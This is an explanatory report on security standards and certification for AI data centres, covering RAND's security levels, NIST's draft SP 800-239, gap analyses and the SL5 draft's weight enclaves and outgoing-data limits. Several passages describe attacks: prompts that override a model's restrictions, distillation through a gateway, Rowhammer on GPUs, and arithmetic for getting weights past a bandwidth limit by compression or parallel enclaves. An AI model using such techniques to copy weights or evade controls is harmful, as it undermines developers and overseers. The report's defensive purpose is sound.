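# Security certification for AI data centres and chips, and how supply-chain risk is assessed

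## What an AI data centre contains and what a security certificate says about it

An AI data centre is a site full of computers that train AI models and run the trained models for users. To certify its security, an independent body checks the site against a written standard and, if it passes, formally states that it meets the standard. Ordinary data centres have widely used standards, but *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices specific to AI sites. According to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), operators are left to treat an AI site like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own rules.

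The worry behind the drafting is mostly theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief would pay only the running costs and would also escape the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The size of the weights helps the defender. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and it is difficult to move them out of a building unnoticed.

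The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security should be designed into AI data centres while they are still being planned. Companies building them in the US raised their spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. IAPS holds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to retrofit, and that some cannot be added later. The cost argument is plausible for software and hard to dispute for buildings and chips. An operator can tighten a password rule in an afternoon, but would have to rebuild a finished hall to add radio shielding, or replace a chip to add a missing circuit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, therefore begins with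 slow items such as facility construction and hardware procurement. It warns that chip makers need years to develop hardware security features, so buyers who want them have to ask while the chip is still being designed.

IAPS also gives an economic reason for not leaving security to each company. A firm that loses its model does not bear all the harm, because the loss also hurts national security and competitors, so the firm will tend to spend too little on protection. Governments could require a standard in their purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers.

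### From the fence to the chips

The outermost layer is the perimeter and the building, with its guards, doors and visitor logs. The walls also matter against attackers who stay outside, because electronic equipment gives off electromagnetic and other emissions that someone with the right instruments can use to infer secrets such as encryption keys.

Power and cooling equipment accounts for much of the engineering in an AI data centre. A failure in the operational technology, meaning the computers that run this equipment, can stop the site just as a network failure can, because accelerators have to shut down without cooling. Chip vendors now treat power and cooling as part of the computing system. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) describes a programme in which NVIDIA sets technical requirements for battery storage and liquid cooling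 systems and qualifies other companies' products against them.

The data centre also contains racks of servers. Each server has ordinary processors, firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware) and usually several accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units. A stack of very fast memory sits in the same package as the accelerator. During training, this memory holds the weights, the training data and the gradients, which are used to correct the weights. The memory is a sensitive location because its data is normally unencrypted while the chip calculates.

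A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so the chips must exchange results constantly. One kind of link connects accelerators within a rack and another connects the racks, which lets tens of thousands of chips work like a single computer. Conventional security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a site, but most traffic in a training cluster moves from machine to machine, at volumes that make such inspection impractical. FAI considers this one of the main areas where existing standards fit poorly.

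Storage holds the training data, the models and checkpoints, which are records of a model's state saved during training. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints frequently so that they can resume from the last one. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a site that trains one model may have many copies to guard, with more added as training continues.

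Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server, read its temperature or replace its firmware remotely. The controller runs independently of the server's main operating system and connects to its own network. An intruder who controls it can change how the server starts, at a level below the software that would normally detect an intrusion.

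### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson sort this equipment by function. They take their scheme from NIST's earlier work on high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, and divide an AI data centre into four zones:

- The *computing zone* contains the servers, the accelerators and the fast network between them. Data preparation, training and the running of models happen here.
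- The *data storage zone* contains the layered storage systems, with training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- The *access zone* is the connection to the outside. It checks the identity of users and administrators, receives requests to the models through a gateway, and moves datasets in and out.
- The *management zone* contains the systems with which staff configure, monitor and log everything else.

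The division is useful to an assessor because different people use each zone. The access zone has to accept requests from strangers. Few people use the management zone, but a mistake or an intruder there can affect every machine on the site. A single server may also belong to two zones, with its accelerators in the computing zone and its management controller wired to the management zone, so an assessor who just checks off each server will miss something.

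The four zones in the draft cover only the computing environment. The draft leaves the site's perimeter, building, operational technology, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative.

### Secure by design and trusted computing

A site is secure by design when protection is part of its architecture and default settings from the first drawings. Guo and Tomlinson pair this with what they call verification by design, planning the tests, monitoring and compliance checks just as early. This helps anyone who wants a certificate later, because an auditor can only examine records that somebody arranged to keep.

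Trusted computing applies a similar idea to a single machine. An infected operating system can report that it is clean, so the checking starts in hardware, with a component called the root of trust. This protected component holds cryptographic keys, and an attacker should be unable to alter it. When the machine starts, a check that relies on the root of trust covers the first piece of firmware before it runs. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. "Trusted" here means relied upon rather than proven secure, because nothing beneath the root checks it, and a flaw in it undermines every later check.

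Attestation lets somebody outside a machine check which hardware, firmware and software it is running. The machine produces signed evidence, which the recipient compares with the expected configuration. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated while the machine processes it, so that even the operator of the data centre cannot read it. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to have their own root of trust and attestation, so that the accelerators can protect a model even if the server is compromised.

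### The vocabulary of certification

Under the international definition quoted in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a standard is a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules or characteristics for repeated use. Several documents with "standard" in their title do not yet meet this definition. For example, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is version 0.1 and still open to corrections.

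Security standards consist largely of controls, which are specific safeguards. A baseline is the minimum set of controls for every site or system in a category. An overlay adapts an existing catalogue of controls to one kind of system by listing additions and changes. The usual catalogue in the United States is NIST's SP 800-53, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements as an overlay on it so that an organisation already using the catalogue can easily see what is new.

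Suppose a catalogue of security controls includes dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action before the system allows it. The baseline for office systems omits this control because few office files justify the trouble. An overlay for AI sites restores it and requires it whenever anyone copies model weights. An operator that announces on its website that it follows the rule has made a self-declaration. An audit firm then checks three months of copying records, finds forty copies with two approvals and one with a single approval, and records this in an auditor's report. A certification body reads the report, decides whether the lapse matters and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. An accreditation body had earlier examined the certification body and confirmed that it was competent to do this work.

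The certificate is therefore a decision based on the evidence in the auditor's report. The report can be unfavourable, and a customer who obtains it usually learns more than one who sees only the certificate. Carnahan and Phelps add a stage called surveillance, in which the certifier keeps checking whether an issued certificate still holds.

What separates a self-declaration from a certificate is who makes the judgement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of the trade, calls an assessment first-party when the operator or supplier carries it out, second-party when a customer or other user does, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. Certification and accreditation both require a third party, as StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* sets out. Hiring an outsider is not enough. If a consultant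 audits a site on behalf of the operator and under its control, the vocabulary still classes the work as first-party, however impressive the letterhead. (Certifiers also use the word "attestation" for the formal statement they issue, which has nothing to do with the signed evidence that a machine produces.)

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of AI security rely heavily on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale defines each level by the attacker that a system at that level should stop.

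| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, or experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional, opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups that give the target low priority |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
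| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, including states able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5, the highest level, it says only that a system "could plausibly" claim to thwart them. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

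To assign safeguards to the levels, RAND's team listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The team generally placed a safeguard against a given method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method, and each level includes all the safeguards of the levels below. The team interviewed 32 experts in all, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would suffice against everybody, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore has much less expert agreement behind it than a claim to have reached SL2.

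The scale also covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage or the poisoning of training data. Research ideas leak in other ways, such as in a short conversation, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for them.

RAND introduced the scale in a 2024 report and presented its lists of safeguards as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The report does not show how secure any laboratory is today, and there is little public evidence on that question. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and noted that none of this is publicly stated.

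### Conformity and security

A certificate shows that a site met a chosen set of requirements on a given date, but a model can still be stolen from a certified site.

The assurance a certificate gives depends largely on who chose the requirements and what they left out. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but ignores the heating element gives no assurance that the pot is safe. A certificate that covered only the four zones would have the same defect, since somebody could still walk in through a badly guarded door or tamper with a server before delivery.

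The date matters because AI sites change quickly. Traditional audits produce what Guo and Tomlinson call "point-in-time snapshots", while operators keep updating models and moving data across distributed storage. Surveillance shortens the gap between snapshots, but only continuous checking can close it.

Consistently meeting well-chosen security requirements makes theft harder but does not rule it out. RAND points to severe breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. It also stresses that strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker needs only one route to the weights. A certified site may guard its copy of a model well while a researcher keeps another on a less protected system elsewhere, and the site's certificate would still be accurate if that second copy were stolen.

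## Setting the scope and checking general security standards against it

Certification begins with a scope statement, a short text that defines what the assessor will examine. It identifies the object to certify, the assets that need protection, and the attacker and harm that the safeguards should withstand. A poorly defined scope undermines all the later work. An operator can also deliberately limit the scope to the part of its site that is easy to certify and still receive an impressive certificate.

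A certificate can cover a chip model, a server, a building, an operator or a cloud service. A certificate for a chip model covers the design and the samples a laboratory tested, so it cannot show whether somebody tampered with the chip in a particular rack. A building can have a valid certificate for its doors, power and cooling while the servers inside still use factory passwords. A certificate for an operator covers how the company manages security at the sites it chose to list, and one for a cloud service covers the service in whatever buildings it runs in. The scope is hard to define for AI because a single training run can span several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which joins distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train together. A certificate for a building would not cover those cables, though Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers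 can target such connections.

The assets include the weights, the checkpoints, the training data, the developer's algorithms and the training run itself, which an attacker can spoil without stealing anything. RAND's five levels are a convenient shorthand for describing the attacker, but they concern only the theft of weights, so a scope statement that also covers sabotage or interruption has to describe those attackers separately.

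It matters which harm the operator puts first, because the remedies conflict. An operator that fears interruption saves many checkpoints and keeps them in several places, and each one is another copy to steal. An operator that fears theft may cut the network at the first odd signal, which causes the interruption itself. For a training site, a usable statement might read:

> This certificate covers Company Y's operation of Hall 3 at Site X: the servers, accelerators, management network and checkpoint storage, and the cooling controls that serve them. The safeguards should prevent attackers up to SL3, including insiders and contractors, from stealing weights or checkpoints or altering them unnoticed. The certificate does not cover service interruptions or copies of the weights held elsewhere.

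### A landlord, a cloud company and a laboratory

Suppose a landlord owns the building, a cloud company owns the servers in it, and an AI laboratory rents the servers to train a model. A Cisco brochure for customers of specialised GPU clouds makes the provider responsible for the building, power, cooling, accelerators and the network that links them. The customer is responsible for the operating system, GPU drivers, data and model weights. Cisco sells products for the customer's half, but the split is a reasonable starting point. However, it treats the provider as one company, whereas in this example the landlord and the cloud company divide the provider's duties.

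The landlord might hold a certificate for the building under a standard such as ANSI/TIA-942-C, one of those the Telecommunications Industry Association promotes in *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*. The cloud company and the laboratory might each hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its own management of information security and a SOC 2 report from an auditor. A customer who saw all these documents could easily conclude that somebody had checked everything.

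For example, the landlord's, the cloud company's and the laboratory's audits can all miss the management network. The landlord's technicians may have laid its cables, the cloud company operates the management controllers, and the server maker writes their firmware. The landlord has no reason to include any of this in its certificate. The cloud company's certificate covers it only if the scope includes the company's internal management systems as well as the service that customers see. The laboratory's auditor has nothing to test, because the laboratory controls the operating system and the controllers work beneath it. An intruder on that network could still change how a server starts and so reach the weights.

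A cooling contractor poses a similar problem. The landlord hires a firm to adjust the pumps over a remote connection and judges it mainly on whether the hall stays cool. Someone who hijacks the connection can stop the pumps, which forces the accelerators to shut down and halts the laboratory's training run. If the cooling controls share a network with the cloud company's equipment, the intruder may be able to reach that equipment too. The firm's technicians also carry tools past the racks, and the laboratory may not know that these technicians exist.

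The records needed for an audit may also be split between the parties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is an industry association's guide for auditors of companies that develop models. It includes a check that door logs identify entry to the accelerators and that someone can match those entries to records of access to the model. In the example, the landlord keeps the door log and the laboratory keeps the access records, so nobody can match them unless a contract obliges the landlord to share the log.

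The Alliance's remedy is a responsibility matrix. Each company marks every control in the Alliance's catalogue as its own, inherited from a supplier, or left to the customer. It reviews its own matrix and those of its main suppliers at least once a year. The method works if the matrices agree, so an assessor should compare them all and look for controls that each party has assigned to somebody else. The catalogue lists five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. A landlord is none of these, so the cloud company has to treat the landlord as a supplier.

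The parties have to settle by contract whatever the matrix leaves open, and their interests differ. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" at shared sites: users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from sabotage, and operators have to protect the machines from code that customers bring in. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that the NIST draft presents security as a shared responsibility but focuses more on operators' duties. The firm advises companies to ask NIST for flexibility here, so the division of duties may still change.

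### What the general standards require and what proof they produce

Of the usual security standards, only the AI Controls Matrix was written even partly for AI training sites. The standards also differ considerably in the evidence they give an outsider.

| Document | What it asks of an organisation | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Set a scope, assess the risks, choose controls, audit the results and correct faults | Certificate from a certification body |
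| SOC 2 | Operate controls that meet set criteria for security and, optionally, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy | Auditor's report |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Select controls from a catalogue, starting from a low, moderate or high baseline | No certificate from NIST; an assessor's report or a government agency's authorisation |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Compare current and desired results in governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering | No certificate; a profile written by the organisation |
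| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Implement the controls that fit its role in building, hosting or using AI | Published self-assessment, or an independent audit added to ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 |

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing security under which the organisation sets its own scope and decides which risks to treat. It then compares the controls it has chosen with the 93 listed in an annex and explains any omissions in a Statement of Applicability. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have quite different safeguards. A laboratory could certify its head office and leave out the training cluster, so a customer needs to see the scope and the Statement of Applicability as well as the certificate.

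A SOC 2 examination ends in a report rather than a certificate, so the Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Choose the Right AI Standard* lists ISO/IEC 27001 as certifiable and SOC 2 as not. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, and describes the tests and any failures, which gives a customer much more information. The company may leave a supplier's controls out of the examination and state what it assumes the supplier does. The cloud company could therefore get a clean report without the auditor checking that the landlord locks the doors.

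NIST SP 800-53 is far more specific. It contains more than a thousand controls and refinements to them, including the dual authorisation described earlier, and each organisation adapts a baseline set to its own system. It is voluntary for most private companies, but Wiley Rein notes that federal contractors must implement it under procurement rules and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is more general. It lists results that an organisation should achieve and lets it choose the methods, which helps managers plan but gives assessors no pass mark.

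Only the AI Controls Matrix treats models as a separate subject. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and includes all of the Cloud Security Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, according to the Alliance's announcement, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). Thirteen of the objectives form a domain on model security. One requires the developer to calculate a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) for each checkpoint, and to compare it with the original at least once a year and after the checkpoint changes hands. Another requires a digital signature on each model, which the recipient verifies whenever the model changes hands or comes out of storage.

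The guidelines for auditors vary in quality. In the edition for model providers, the entry on secure file formats describes the duties of a different role, evidently by mistake. Other parts are direct and useful. For example, an auditor who receives a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate should confirm that its scope includes the training environment.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes an assurance programme with two levels. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers, with an optional automated check. The Alliance calls the result a certification, but this report treats it as a self-declaration because no third party audits the company. Level 2 requires an independent audit. The Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) treats Level 2 as an extension of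 an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 scope (the latter is a management standard for AI) and adds a scoring model for how well the company manages its controls. If the scope being extended covers only the head office, the Level 2 certificate would still not cover the cluster.

A standard with "AI" in its title does not necessarily cover the data centre. Bregkou compared the Alliance's matrix with other frameworks and found that 110 of the matrix's 247 objectives have no counterpart in NIST's AI risk framework or its companion on generative AI, and 85 have none in the EU AI Act. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, lacks 104 of the objectives. It omits 97 of those by design because it leaves matters such as physical security and staff to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The Alliance measured the other frameworks against its own matrix, so the comparison cannot show what the matrix lacks.

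### Where the standards stop fitting

FAI looked for such shortcomings in its February 2026 gap analysis of widely used standards, including all five in the table. It asked where AI training violates the standards' assumptions about a site's architecture, its points of enforcement and what defenders can see. Such an analysis can show that a standard has no category for a checkpoint, but not how often sites that follow the standard lose one.

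FAI restricted the analysis to data centres with one owner and one tenant that train frontier models, and tried not to depend on any one maker's hardware. The restriction keeps the problem manageable, but it leaves out the landlord, the cloud company and the laboratory, along with the risks of sharing machines. As an example of these risks, Guo and Tomlinson note that if an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains. FAI's six gaps are therefore a minimum for a shared site.

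The best-known gap concerns network traffic. Accelerators exchange their results through remote direct memory access, in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its operating system. A firewall at the perimeter can't inspect this traffic because it stays inside the building, and security software on the server may not detect it either. An inspection device inside the network would have to keep up with very large bursts of data, and since the chips wait for one another, a delay on one link slows the whole run. SecurityWeek, reporting an analysis by Lava Labs, describes these networks as often unencrypted and poorly monitored. An intruder who controls one server may therefore be able to reach the others with little resistance.

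A single intrusion can do more damage if it reaches the management plane, the systems that control the machines. These include the management controllers and the software that assigns jobs, updates firmware and configures the network. Someone who captures the firmware update system can send altered firmware to every server it updates, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove that firmware. An assessor who ranks systems by the data they store could easily rank management systems too low, because they hold no model weights. FAI wants operators to class them as "Tier-0", the most privileged systems on the site, and to isolate their networks.

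General security standards leave a gap in hardware and firmware, partly for commercial reasons. Accelerators, network cards and switches run their own firmware, and a flaw in that firmware can undermine the protections that depend on it. Under general standards, buyers are expected to set security requirements for suppliers, which assumes that they can switch if a supplier refuses. Few companies make the main AI components, so an operator may have to accept a product without the security changes it wants.

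Checkpoints differ from ordinary backups because training software must be able to write and read these copies of the model readily. An attacker who alters one can corrupt everything trained from it afterwards. The AI Controls Matrix reduces this risk, because a signature check each time a checkpoint is loaded should expose the alteration. The yearly minimum for comparing hashes is much too infrequent for files that a site writes throughout a training run. Neither measure detects theft, since a copied file keeps the same hash and signature. FAI therefore asks operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system with strict access controls.

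The same volumes of traffic make detection and response harder, as does the disruption caused by stopping work. The standard advice after an intrusion is to isolate the affected machine. In a training cluster, isolating one machine can halt thousands of others, so managers will hesitate, which gives an intruder more time. Hardware faults make the decision harder. Guo and Tomlinson describe chips that silently return wrong results because of manufacturing defects, and sabotage could look much the same at first. FAI found no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or the poisoning of a training run, and recommends that operators define these incidents and prepare a response plan for each.

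The last gap is in physical security, where ordinary standards focus on people who try to enter. A capable state may instead attack the cooling controls or pick up electromagnetic emissions from outside. FAI found that current data centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against emissions except at classified sites. Physical audits have also changed little for AI so far. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* reuse the instructions for ordinary cloud sites when covering perimeters, entry points and surveillance. Those instructions mostly direct the auditor to policies, barriers and logs.

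### Why FAI prefers overlays

FAI considers the existing standards effective in the settings they were written for, and regards many of their controls as the foundation of security at an AI site too. Such a site still needs individual staff accounts and locked doors, for example. A new standard written from scratch would have to repeat all of these controls before it addressed accelerators.

It therefore recommends overlays that start from the high baseline of SP 800-53. The operator keeps the controls that fit, adds weights, checkpoints and training runs to the list of critical assets, and records where the accelerator and management networks need a substitute for the usual safeguard. The industry task force behind the SL5 draft also chose SP 800-53. Assessors can still use evidence already collected for the ordinary controls, so only the additions require new work.

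FAI presents these steps as measures to use until a dedicated standard exists, though it also wants overlays to be the main route to standardisation. The case for overlays is convincing for gaps that come from missing definitions, such as the status of a checkpoint. It is weaker for the accelerator network, where an overlay can require stricter isolation of the cluster but cannot add an inspection point that the hardware lacks. Engineers would have to build one, and FAI hopes that a precise list of gaps will help them do so.

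## Draft standards written for AI data centres

Independent bodies cannot yet certify a site against any of the published draft standards for AI data centres. An operator planning a new building still has reason to study the drafts, since some of their requirements take years to meet and may well carry over into a later standard.

NIST is involved in most of the American work. Guo and Tomlinson's four-zone analysis is NIST's draft SP 800-239. NIST also held an online workshop in July 2026. The announcement, *Securing AI Data Center* (NIST, 2026), presents the workshop as part of an effort to write standards for secure AI data centres, which the US government's AI Action Plan had called for. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists two further drafts, a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and a RAND standard for level SL3. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues of the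 SL5 Task Force aims for the top of RAND's scale. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) asked companies and researchers for advice on a research programme that could supply the technology for later standards.

| Draft | Author | Status | Attacker | Coverage | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-239 | NIST | Initial public draft, July 2026 | No single attacker; a list of threats | Computing environment | None; voluntary advice |
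| AI Data Center Security Standard Framework | CAISI, part of NIST | Workshop talk, July 2026 | Not on the agenda | Not on the agenda | Not on the agenda |
| SL3 Standard | RAND | Workshop talk, July 2026 | Judging by the name, criminal groups and insiders | Not on the agenda | Not on the agenda |
| SL5 Standard 0.1 | SL5 Task Force | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | The most capable states | Network, building, machines, staff and suppliers, limited to slow items | The operator certifies itself |
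| Secure AI infrastructure | UK government | Research programme; call closed 28 February 2026 | "Sophisticated attackers" | Eight research areas | None; no requirements yet |

These documents are still changing. Comments on SP 800-239 closed on 25 September 2026, according to Guo and Tomlinson's publication page. An apparent preview copy of the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, updated on 4 June, is still numbered 0.1. Readers looking for the CAISI framework may need to search under two names, because by October the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, was calling NIST's centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (NSA, 2026).

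### NIST's analysis of the computing environment

NIST already has a threat analysis and an overlay for scientific supercomputers. Guo and Tomlinson ask what changes when a supercomputer is used to train and run AI models instead, and intend their answer as groundwork for later guidelines.

One large change is who can reach the machine. A data centre that offers a model to the public has a gateway that accepts requests from customers and their software all day. In a distillation attack, someone uses that gateway to copy the model without stealing its weights, by sending many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. The attack is hard to stop because each question may be legitimate. Other attackers hide instructions in a prompt to override the model's restrictions, or flood the service with prompts that take an unusual amount of computation.

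The draft also covers attacks on the systems behind the gateway. Customers often share a server through virtual machines, and a malicious customer may break out of a virtual machine into the server itself. Researchers have shown that Rowhammer, a technique that corrupts memory by exploiting its physical design, works on GPUs and can badly reduce a model's accuracy. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, since they act on their own inside the site.

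Guo and Tomlinson recommend that the operator log prompts and responses at the gateway and have another AI system screen prompts before they reach the model. Inside the site, records of who used which data and which version of a model help staff notice odd behaviour, and auditors can examine them later. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend zero trust, in which the site continuously checks every user, device and program, even those already inside the network. They would combine it with a hardware root of trust and confidential computing, and require a person to approve critical actions such as putting a new model into service.

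One engineering recommendation, dynamic replay, also affects security. After a fault, it recomputes only the lost part of a training step, so the operator does not have to return to the last checkpoint. If that works reliably, a site might save fewer checkpoints and so have fewer copies of the model to guard.

An assessor could not use SP 800-239 to pass or fail a site. It calls for "sufficient monitoring and logging", for example, but sets no period for keeping logs and no test of whether they would reveal a distillation attack. It also warns about hardware backdoors and theft by employees but gives no rules for choosing suppliers or screening staff, because a related effort will cover those subjects, along with the building and its operational technology. An operator who followed SP 800-239 completely would still need other standards for all of these.

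### The CAISI framework and RAND's SL3 standard

NIST may intend to combine the separate pieces of its guidance in the CAISI framework. At the workshop, Tomlinson was listed to present the framework immediately before Guo's talk on the computing environment. Tomlinson also chaired the session on operational technology, construction and physical security, and there were breakout groups on facilities and the supply chain. SP 800-239 omits these subjects. However, this inference rests on titles and names, and the framework could be much narrower.

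The agenda lists only a title and a speaker, Jair Aguirre, for the RAND standard. The standard targets SL3, which many more sites could realistically reach than SL5. IAPS recommends developing an AI data centre standard in phases, starting with a baseline of current best practice. An SL3 standard would fit that approach better than the SL5 draft. It would probably also be easier for a certifier to test, because an assessor can imitate a criminal group far more convincingly than a major intelligence service.

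### The SL5 network and its enclaves

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 and was hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. The institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI laboratories, data centre operators, chip providers and national security officials among the participants. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a note that being named does not imply endorsement.

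By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to work at that level now. It is mainly planning for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. The drafters expect such a laboratory to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and they expect other states to try very hard to steal the model. The draft therefore assumes an extreme attacker.

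The protected network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It may extend to several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, but traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. The network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the protected models and the systems that need direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning and running a model happen there, as does research on a model's internal workings.

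The enclaves run only software on an approved list. Staff have to test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters, and the accelerators should check the signature again before running it. Nobody may develop code interactively inside the enclaves. Another risk is that an attacker could combine approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data. The draft suggests having the firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that have been verified as a whole.

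A researcher with an idea for a better training method writes the code at a terminal on the protected network but outside the enclave. An AI model can also write and run experiments there, in confined environments, without a full human review of the code. If the idea works on a small model, the researcher submits the code for testing and signing. The enclave then runs the code on the protected model and sends back a summary of the results. The researcher never handles the weights, and an intruder who took over the terminal could not simply copy them.

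The SL5 draft and SP 800-239 describe different kinds of site. Much of SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson) covers a public gateway, which the SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) does not allow. A company that wanted to sell access to a protected model would have to run a copy outside the SL5 network, where the protection would not apply.

### The limit on outgoing data

The enclave's most distinctive safeguard is a hardware device that limits how much data can leave per second. It relies on the size of the weights. A thief who has defeated every other safeguard still has to get terabytes through a narrow connection. The time this takes is easy to calculate:

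> time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ limit in bits per second

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The same connection can carry roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text per second, so researchers could still receive a great deal of written output.

The draft lists specific thresholds as an open question. Organisations are to choose a limit according to the model's size and the attacker. Ninety-three days would be too short against an attacker prepared to work for years, unless somebody noticed the leak in the meantime, and the limit is meant to hold even if nobody does. To protect a one-terabyte model for two years with the limit alone, a laboratory would have to set it at about 127 kilobits per second.

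An attacker willing to accept a slightly worse model could compress the weights before sending them. If the enclave stores each weight in 16 bits, reducing it to 4 would shorten the transfer from 93 days to 23. A laboratory may also keep the same model in several enclaves, each with its own connection. An attacker who controlled ten of them could take a tenth of the uncompressed model from each and finish in a little over nine days. An assessor should therefore calculate the limit from the smallest useful copy of the model and the combined capacity of the connections from all the enclaves that hold it.

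Legitimate traffic slows the theft. If ordinary results fill nine-tenths of the connection and the thief has to hide the stolen data in the rest, the theft takes about two and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the outgoing data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending out a general plan for an experiment that a weaker model outside can carry out in detail. They state that the method assumes the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Where that is untrue, the operator needs another safeguard.

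The limit does little to prevent the theft of small amounts of information. A 256-bit encryption key would pass through in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a megabyte of source code in eight seconds. An employee can also memorise a new training method and leave with it. For this reason, RAND's work on algorithmic insights treats people as a large part of the problem and compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the part they need, as a core principle. The limit also does not prevent sabotage, because harmful data and code travel into the data centre.

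Portable drives are a more awkward exception because the draft requires them for any transfer too large for the connection. The drives must be encrypted, but one that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. Protection therefore depends on the encryption keys, the guards and the people who approve the copy. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on model weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

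### Staff vetting

Thiergart and colleagues divide all jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

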